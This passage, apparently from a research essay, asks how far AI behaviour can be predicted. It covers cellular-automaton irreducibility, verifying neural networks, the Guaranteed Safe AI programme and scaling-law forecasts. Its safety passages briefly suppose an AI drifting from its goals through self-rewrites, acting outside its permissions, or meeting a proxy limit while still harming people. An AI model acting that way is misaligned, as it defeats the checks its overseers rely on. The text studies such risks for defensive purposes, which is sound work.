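Failing to find a shortcut for Rule 30 doesn't prove that it is irreducible, since someone who had never met Pascal's triangle might think Rule 90 had no shortcut either. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules that look random or complex are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, Rule 110, which can imitate any computer if it has the right starting row. A method that could answer every question about Rule 110's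 eventual behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't rule out a method that reaches step one million early. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), acknowledged that irreducibility has no exact definition, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. For lack of a better definition, they equated irreducibility with undecidability, the absence of any method guaranteed to give an answer.

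The philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on a similar idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. By this definition, Rule 30's pattern is weakly emergent if there really is no shortcut, but Rule 90's is not, even if it surprises newcomers. Nobody can predict a weakly emergent property before the first simulation, except by luck. Anyone can predict it afterwards, because the same rule and starting row always give the same result. This helps AI developers less, since each new model has a new design or new data.

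Engineers usually set up a system so that they can foresee its behaviour by standard mathematical or logical methods. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram concluded that this almost always makes the behaviour too simple for human-like thinking. He strongly suspected that rather simple rules could carry out most of the core processes of such thinking, although the system would also need a human-like base of experience. Language models fit that suspicion quite well, since they consist of simple units trained on a vast amount of human writing. But engineers need to foresee only the behaviours they rely on, as people did when they built computers in Conway's Game of Life.

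### Predicting a summary instead of every cell

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for ways to predict part of what each of the 256 elementary rules does without working out the rest. They used coarse-graining, which means describing a system by summaries so that nobody has to keep track of the details. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a summary, which turns each possible block into a single symbol.
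3. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible group of three neighbouring blocks, and summarise what the middle block becomes.
4. Check that groups with the same three summaries always give the same result. If they do, the results make up a new rule that runs on the summaries alone. If not, try another summary or another block size.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell will be live at the next step if it and both neighbours are live now, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as live only if all three cells were. These blocks followed Rule 128, in which a cell will be live at the next step only if it and both neighbours are live now.

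One can easily check by hand that, under Rule 146, three live cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a three-cell block is fully live after three steps exactly when that block and both its neighbours were fully live at the start.

Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is live after t steps only if it and the t cells on each side were all live at the start. This makes it possible to tell whether a given block of Rule 146 will be fully live after three million steps without running either rule. The block will be fully live if the 2,000,001 blocks centred on it are fully live now.

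Everything else about Rule 146 remains as hard to predict as it was. Changing a few cells at the start can have effects that spread without limit. But if the change doesn't alter the starting summaries, it doesn't alter any later ones, because the histories with and without the change differ only in ways the summaries ignore. An irreducible system can therefore still have predictable summary behaviour.

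Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these simplifications are of little use. Rule 110 is one of the 240 because it never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. A summary that marks only the blocks containing that sequence will be blank from the first summary step onwards. That prediction is correct, but Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called it trivial, and nobody can predict Rule 110's behavior in general.

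One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's better examples is Rule 184, a crude model of one-lane traffic, in which a summary of two-cell blocks keeps track of empty road, moving traffic and jams. They also simplified Albert and Culik's automaton, which has 14 states per cell and can imitate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik had left part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in so that cells kept their state. The resulting system has a four-state summary that never changes. It records three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity.

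Rule 30 was among the 16 rules they couldn't simplify. They suspected that these rules do have such summaries and that finding them would take more computing power, but they weren't sure. The table of results for large blocks is enormous but follows entirely from one tiny rule, so they reasoned that it has a lot of structure. In experiments with randomly generated rules, they found summaries more often when the table had more structure, although they couldn't prove the connection.

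Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search with a program that builds each summary gradually and abandons it at the first contradiction. On an ordinary laptop, they checked every way of turning one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new simplifications, but none for the 16 rules. They left open how to prove that a rule has no such summary at any block size.

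Designers face a difficulty because the system determines which summaries work. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many rules have several, and people can choose the one that interests them but can't add others. A designer usually starts with a question, such as whether a system will ever act outside its permissions, and there may be no predictable summary that answers it. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement, which is a strict test. Engineers can often use a summary that is right most of the time, but not for a limit that the system must never break.

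### Is human-level AI mathematically impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith make a much stronger claim than Wolfram's. They argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the brain and nervous system mathematically. Their argument also depends on the claims that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software, and that an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.

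They mean that nobody will ever build an AGI, or even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that overcoming the obstacle would take mathematical discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as concluding that no such advance will come.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows a way to model complex systems or that no way can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert that no way can exist, but their evidence is that nobody knows one. Rapaport noted that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but that result has a proof, which shows that assuming a solution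 leads to a contradiction. Rapaport found no comparable proof in their book.

A computer can run an irreducible process, but it can't reach the result much sooner than the process itself does. Irreducibility therefore makes a system hard to predict without preventing anyone from building it, so it doesn't provide the missing proof.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that approximations won't help, because the results will deviate exponentially from reality. That may be true of the details but not of a summary, as with Rule 146. Rapaport answers that every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and people still get by. An AGI would have to perform within the range of human ability, which doesn't require a perfect copy of anyone's brain. It might get the same results by a different procedure.

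In the same book, published in August 2022, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation taken as a whole. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Language models now handle long conversations well enough that the claim looks wrong, unless "appropriately" means without ever making a mistake, a standard that people don't meet either.

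Rapaport argues that AGI is possible, but he does not argue that its behaviour is predictable. He points out that people built steam engines and computers, two of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples, without being able to analyse them completely. A designer could agree with this and still not know what a new machine will do until it is running.

### Summary laws for neural networks

The equivalent of coarse-graining in a neural network is to describe it by a few measurable quantities that obey simple laws, rather than by its individual weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. Most summary quantities don't seem to obey a simple law, so theorists have to find the ones that do.

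One of these is sharpness, which is how strongly the network's error curves upward in the direction where it curves most. Take the simplest case, a single weight w with error ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The slope of the error is sw, so a training step of size η changes the weight to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If s is less than 2/η, the weight moves towards the best value, zero. If s is more than 2/η, each step overshoots zero and lands further away on the other side.

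When researchers train a real network on all its data at once, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. With a step size of 0.01, for example, it settles near 200. The swings stay bounded because they push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Theorists have derived this self-correction mathematically, and their predictions closely match experiments. They can't yet explain quantitatively why sharpness initially climbs in realistic networks, and they have only partly extended the theory to training on small random batches of data, which is how developers normally train large models.

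So a designer can predict one summary quantity, sharpness, from the step size alone, but nobody builds a network to get a particular sharpness. Simon and colleagues themselves put learning mechanics at the opposite end from the "psychology" of models, their term for the study of models' capabilities, personality and goals.

Loss is a more useful quantity to predict. Researchers have found by experiment that it falls along a smooth curve as the amount of training data grows, but Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict in advance how steep the curve will be. They mention recent progress by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who derived the steepness from two properties of the text:

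- The statistical link between two words gets weaker the further apart they are. At a distance of n words, its strength is roughly proportional to n^(−β).
- The next word is easier to predict with more of the preceding text. With n words of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is roughly proportional to n^(−γ).

(Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

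If the training text has P words, random noise in the measured links is about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a link only if it is stronger than the noise. The greatest usable distance n* is therefore where n*^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which gives n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to n*^(−γ), or

P^(−γ/(2β))

As a made-up example, suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.3. Ten times as much text would then let the model use context about three times as far back, and the avoidable loss would drop by about 29%.

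Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style language models from scratch on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The steepness of the measured curves matched the prediction very well, especially for models that could read longer stretches of text. This is a success for derivation because the formula has no constant that the researchers could adjust to fit the curves.

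The prediction still requires training at least one model, however. Nobody can measure γ by counting words, because there are far too many possible contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from how the loss of their best-trained models fell with more context. For the stories, this gave about 0.325. The value was consistent across three kinds of model, so one well-trained model may be enough to predict the curve for others.

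The formula also applies only when data, rather than model size or computing budget, is the limiting factor. It assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within reach, an assumption Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks. Architecture matters only through that assumption. The formula gives the same steepness for any two designs that satisfy it, so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

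## Restricting a design so that its behaviour can be bounded in advance

Designers can decide which behaviour they need to predict, then consider only designs that make it predictable. This gives them more freedom than Israeli and Goldenfeld, who had to accept whatever predictable summaries a rule had.

A chess program's next move may surprise its programmer, but if the program always chooses from a list of legal moves, the programmer knows before its first game that it will never make an illegal one.

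### Predicting only a system's goals

Wilson wanted something similar for AGI. In the 2005 argument with Loosemore, he asked for a single prediction, that the system's goals would never leave a certain region. He wanted it before anyone built the system, because he expected goals to change unpredictably unless the design strongly constrained them. He didn't need to predict particular thoughts or actions, and he agreed that predicting much more than the goals would be impossible. He would allow any amount of emergence within those limits. The system would be complex in some respects and not in others, which he said was already true of plenty of technology.

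To get this guarantee, Wilson proposed restricting how components could interact. Each component would be "rational" in a technical sense that involved Bayesian inference, though he didn't fully explain it, and any combination of rational components in the right framework would also be rational. Loosemore had compared Bayesian designs to flat tiles on a curved floor, but Wilson was in effect saying that some of these designs would work at any scale.

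He didn't claim to have shown this. He thought such a design was probably possible with unlimited computing power, but whether one could run on a real computer was still an open question. The restrictions also ruled out, or made hard to use, all the powerful techniques he knew, including evolved programs and neural networks that change their own connections. He believed he had found good replacements but called this a personal opinion. Today's most capable systems are large trained networks, which don't meet his conditions.

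Wilson later described a fallback in which designers would prove some limits on the system's behaviour, then use calculation and perhaps experiments to show that it would probably stay safe within those limits. His main worry was that an AGI might rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving its goals, the chance that 100 rewrites all preserve them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 rewrites, it is below 1%.

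This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that nothing repairs earlier mistakes. If the first rewrite carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 2%. Wilson accepted that the system might correct flaws in its designers' theory, but the system would need an accurate description of what the theory was meant to achieve.

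### Weak links and contracts

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between them. The weak interaction between groups makes the system easier to predict. His example was a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly between the cubicles in a room but slowly between rooms. We can therefore predict temperatures in one room over the next few minutes while ignoring the other rooms, and over the next day using only the average temperature of each room.

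Near-decomposability gives approximate predictions, because a little heat always gets through the walls. A designer who needs a firm limit can use contracts instead. A contract states what a part will do as long as its inputs and surroundings meet certain conditions. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle from far away, and its parts have these contracts:

- **Sensor.** If there is no fog, the measured distance is within 2 metres of the true distance.
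- **Controller.** Braking starts as soon as the measured distance is 42 metres or less.
- **Brakes.** If the road is dry and the car is within the speed limit, it stops within 35 metres.

When the true distance is 40 metres, the measured distance can't be more than 42, so braking has already started. The car therefore stops at least 5 metres from the obstacle. This proof doesn't depend on how any of the parts work, but it doesn't cover fog or wet roads.

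Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. The proof would fail if the sensor's contract allowed an error of 10 metres, but a limit of one centimetre might be too strict for any real sensor to meet.

When one of the parts is a neural network, designers can work backwards from the safety of the whole system to the contract that the network must satisfy. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language in which people write that contract once and then use it to train the network, check the trained network and prove the rest of the system safe. Designers can therefore prove before training that the system will be safe if the network satisfies its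 contract, but they have to train the network to check whether it does.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

One way to check is to calculate the range of every unit's output. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2a − b), where a and b can each be any number from 0 to 1. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers alone.

1. 2a is between 0 and 2.
2. −b is between −1 and 0.
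3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts 2a − b between −1 and 2.
4. ReLU changes the negative values to zero, so the output is between 0 and 2.

A program can bound a whole network's outputs by calculating each layer's output ranges from its input ranges, then using those output ranges as the input ranges for the next layer. This covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

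The ranges tend to become too wide as the number of layers grows. Suppose a and b are each between 0 and 1, one unit computes s = a + b, another computes d = a − b, and a unit in the next layer computes s + d. Since s is between 0 and 2 and d is between −1 and 1, the method puts s + d between −1 and 3. But s + d equals 2a, which is between 0 and 2. The calculated range is twice as wide as the true one because the method ignores that s and d depend on the same a and b. For example, it reaches the upper limit of 3 by combining s = 2 with d = 1, which is impossible because s = 2 requires b to be 1 and d = 1 requires b to be 0.

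If the next layer also computes s − d, and the network repeats this pair of layers, the error doubles with each pair. After 20 layers the ranges are about 1,000 times too wide. (ReLU doesn't prevent this. Adding a large enough constant to each unit keeps every value positive, where ReLU has no effect.)

A common remedy is to keep track of what the values share. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes sets called zonotopes, which do this by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of some shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Here a = ½ + ½e₁ and b = ½ + ½e₂, which gives

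s = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂
d = ½e₁ − ½e₂
s + d = 1 + e₁

The e₂ terms cancel and the range is exactly 0 to 2.

When the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, as 2a − b can, no single formula of this type describes the result. The program can use a slightly larger set that is sure to contain the result, which loosens the bound, or treat the positive and negative cases separately. Separate cases keep the bounds tight, but 50 such units could produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) cut the number of cases by as much as 96% on some problems.

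The obstacle here is how much work a proof can take, not Rice's theorem. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, checking such properties is NP-hard, so with every known method the work grows explosively in the worst case. Programs that handle large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. Any property they prove holds, but they may fail to prove a property that is true.

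### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers, and researchers compare them in an annual contest. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier can prove that the property holds, find an input that violates it, or stop without an answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers on networks for tasks such as classifying images and avoiding aircraft collisions. One of them, NNV, included a method that handled larger networks better but gave only probabilistic guarantees. Duong, Shriver and colleagues, in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, gave VGG, a type of image classifier, as an example of the "small" networks that verifiers could handle at the time.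 Because networks were growing faster than graphics processors' memory, Duong's team used contracts to divide a network into pieces that a verifier could check separately.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. These are some of its results:

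| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing certain pixels, from one to all 150,528, doesn't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing any pixels by up to 1/255 of full brightness doesn't change the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
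| Text classifiers | 4,000 | A sentence and its rewordings all get the right answer | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The aircraft problems show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first tried them, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

A network's size alone doesn't determine what a verifier can prove about it. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for a network of 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 undecided for networks about 2,000 times smaller. The smaller networks are transformers, the architecture that language models use. Their attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each part of the input affects the others, is harder to bound than layers of ReLU units. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simpler method could easily verify.

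Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but those problems are a poor test for false proofs because the benchmark's makers had removed most images on which they could find a violation. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest.

The proven properties are also narrow. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and a proof that small changes won't alter an answer doesn't make the answer right. For the text classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier then labels. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and only for inputs inside a box around the rewordings that researchers had generated. Another rewording could fall outside that box.

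Designers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this usually makes the network less accurate. For one contest benchmark, Kaulen trained such networks to recognise small photographs. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of full brightness classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly under any such change. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify over 95% of the same photographs correctly, but without guarantees.

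Proofs about language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only for attention in the first two of its twelve layers. Proving something about every possible text is harder still. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only feed inputs to the model might have to try them all. A practical proof therefore needs a restricted set of inputs with a structure the verifier can use, such as texts that follow a simple grammar.

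Designers could instead limit how much each layer can enlarge differences between inputs. But these limits multiply across layers. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the guarantee for the whole network allows it to grow by a factor of about a billion, even if the actual growth is small. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that strict limits would also prevent attention from focusing sharply on particular words, which many tasks require.

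### Checking the outputs of a system nobody can predict

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a programme that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Their approach needs three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
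- A **verifier** produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

One proposed example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The specification would rule out sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxins. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier would check that each sequence's risk was below a fixed limit.

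The verifier can check the whole system in advance or check each output before it takes effect. Checking outputs works like the chess program's list of legal moves. Designers may not know what the AI will propose, but they know beforehand that no proposal will take effect without a proof. They don't know how many useful proposals will pass. Some systems also can't just stop when a proof fails. A self-driving car, for example, needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe halt.

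Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing ranks low, and they count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They also rank world models, placing a simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom and models that experts have fully checked higher.

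Two years later, the programme is still mostly a research plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls formally analysable world models a "vision", although it cites early results on measuring their errors. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use, since errors can also enter when a system observes, plans, acts or updates itself. Verifiers are more developed, but even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in 2026, and the contest doesn't yet require verifiers to supply proofs that someone else can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

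### Can anyone write down the world and the rule?

The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

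Wilson's compounding problem applies here too. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee falls from 99% over 100 steps to 37% over 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, which helps if people can correct the model in between.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so if dangerous systems are possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This doesn't show that people could check those models, because the AI's knowledge might exist only as billions of weights that nobody can interpret. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

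Their solution is to include in the model a set of things people might do, and to require safety in every case. This keeps the model simple, but it has the same weakness as interval bounds. A set wide enough to include everything people do may be so wide that hardly any useful action is provably safe.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing those assumptions into a world model lets outsiders examine them. People who rely on tests also assume, often without saying so, that the world will resemble the tests.

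The specification is also hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could instead limit something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system working towards a goal might find actions that stay within the limit and still hurt people.

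Dalrymple and colleagues argue that designers can sometimes avoid the hardest definitions by writing rules for the whole system. For example, nobody can define mathematically what every pedestrian looks like to a camera, but a collision is much easier to define. They also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding cases where two versions conflict.

AI has so far had mixed success at writing specifications for ordinary software. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, found that language models struggled to write specifications for programs made of several interacting functions. In *ConVer* (2026), the best of three models wrote contracts that let a verifier check 7 of 11 difficult programs, as many as the system's developers managed by configuring it by hand. These models were fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

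AI can help more safely with proofs than with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check a formal proof, so it doesn't matter if an unreliable AI found it. But there is no comparable check that a specification of harm captures what people mean by harm, and even a perfect proof won't cover anything the specification leaves out. AI is also already useful for building verifiers. Over two months, two researchers had Claude write the code for Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest.

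The programme is therefore most promising where the rule is easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. Wilson's rule for AGI is much harder to state. To prove that a system's goals will stay within a region, designers need to describe the region mathematically and identify the system's goals. They can't yet reliably identify the goals of a trained network.

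## Forecasting a large model from small ones

Theorists can derive very little about a language model from its design, and verifiers can prove only narrow properties of much simpler networks. Developers still have to decide whether to spend millions on a training run. They usually do it by training much smaller models and extending the trend:

1. Train a series of small models with one architecture and one recipe, meaning the same kind of data, the same training method and fixed rules for how the settings change with size.
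2. Fit a curve that relates the models' loss to their size, data or computing budget. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.
3. Extend the curve to the large model and record the forecast.
4. Train the large model and compare.

Many papers don't record a forecast in advance, but instead fit a curve to the small models in a family whose large models already exist. This is a weaker test, because a researcher who knows the large models' results can try several curves and keep the one that matches them.

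The AI researcher Sam Bowman wrote that scaling laws precisely predict some "coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be (quoted in Willison, 2023). He thought this was unusual in the history of software and a powerful tool for driving investment, since a team can propose a project costing many millions with reasonable confidence that it will produce something valuable.

### A worked forecast

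The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Then they fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss at the end of training.
- N is its number of parameters.
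- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can always guess the next word.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. B and β work in the same way as A and α.

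The fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. These values are empirical, not derived from theory. They apply only to one architecture, one body of text and one way of training, so a developer who changes any of these has to fit them again.

Hoffmann's team then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. That is over four times the size of the largest model behind the fit and nearly three times as much text. The formula gives

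```
E                                       1.693
406.4 / 70,000,000,000^0.3392           0.085
410.7 / 1,400,000,000,000^0.2849        0.142

-----
L                                       1.921
```

(The last digit is off by one because of rounding.) A model would get a loss of 1.92 if it gave every correct token a probability of about 15%.

An earlier model called Gopher used the same computing budget for 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. The same sum for Gopher comes to 1.967, so the formula predicts that Chinchilla will perform better, although it is a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did perform better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

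### Two fits to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the results from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This disagrees with the original about both models:

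| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Gopher | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's advantage | 0.046 | 0.026 |

Both fits predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for the other model, but their predictions for Chinchilla differ by 0.053, which is more than the gap either fit predicts between the two models. The difference also grows with further extrapolation. For a model with thirty times Chinchilla's parameters and thirty times its training text, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.77 and the refit predicts 1.86.

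The two fits also give different advice about how to spend a budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less text. The best split is where the gain from the extra parameters exactly cancels the loss from the missing text, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the original constants make the left side 0.029 and the right side 0.041, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more tokens. The refit makes both sides 0.028, so they balance almost exactly. The original constants therefore imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refit about 20. Chinchilla had 20 because Hoffmann's team also analysed their experiments in two other ways, which gave roughly that ratio.

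Besiroglu and colleagues traced the bad fit to a small mistake by the original team, which had averaged the errors over its models instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team later confirmed. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. It reported a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken around 600,000 training runs.

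An older scaling law was wrong because of how its models were trained. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Developers normally reduce the size of each training update gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training looked less effective than it was. Kaplan's curves were smooth, and developers followed them for about two years, training most of the largest models on roughly 300 billion tokens.

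The choice of formula also affects the forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the small models in Pythia, a published family, and used them to forecast the large ones. A formula without the floor E predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Including a floor cut the average error on one test from 22% to 6% for one version of the family, and from 22% to 10% for another. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival on another collection of runs. The two were about equally accurate on the most distant models when fitted to all the small runs. With a more limited set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times larger.

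Physicists have some idea why loss falls along a curve of roughly this shape. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a simplified model in which the data has a few strong patterns and a long tail of weaker ones, whose strengths follow a power law. The loss then follows a power law too, and the best plan is to increase parameters and data together. In that model, the regularity comes from the data. This explanation doesn't help a designer work out from an architecture what a network will be able to do.

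### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the most famous forecast of this kind. The company fitted a simpler curve, with only the computing budget C in it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the floor, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own internal code, which wasn't in the training data, and reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

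OpenAI made this forecast shortly after training had started, without using any partial results, though people often describe it as made before training. The timing hardly weakens it as a test of the method, but OpenAI had already committed the money. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI kept the model's size, architecture, data and computing budget secret.

OpenAI wrote that it had designed its training methods to behave predictably at many scales, because tuning a model as large as GPT-4 by trial and error isn't feasible. It used the same methods to train the small models. The company had looked for a way of building networks that follow a predictable curve and kept using it, so its result doesn't show that every large network follows one.

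### Choosing the settings for a model nobody can tune

A large model with badly chosen settings will perform worse than the curve predicts, so forecasters need a rule for carrying settings over from small models. The most important setting is the training step size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) proposed tuning a small network and transferring its settings to a large one without further tuning. Their theory specifies how the settings should change with width, the number of units in each layer.

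The main idea is fairly simple. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results.

- **At the start**, the weights are random. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the total grows only in proportion to √n. The starting weights should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√n.
- **During training**, a common method called Adam moves every weight by roughly the step size η, however steep the slope is. These movements tend to reinforce one another, so the total shifts by about nη. To keep the shift the same in a wider network, η should shrink in proportion to 1/n.

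For example, if the best step size for a network 256 units wide is 0.004, the middle layers of a network 4,096 units wide should use 0.00025. Without the second rule, a wide network would start well but overshoot as soon as training began.

This is derived from the design, and it saves a great deal of money. But someone still has to find the 0.004 by experiment. The theory predicts a good setting, but it doesn't predict what the trained network will do.

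The theory is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and its rule for width doesn't cover everything else that grows. Depth needed its own theory, which Yang and others published in 2024 as *Tensor Programs VI*. Longer training needs different settings too, as the trouble with Kaplan's timetable showed. The best size for each training batch can change as training gets longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the later, reward-based stage of training, small batches did better at first but larger ones eventually overtook them. A developer who tuned the batch size on short runs would have chosen too small a batch. The ranking of different architectures can also change with scale.

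### Forecasts on record before training

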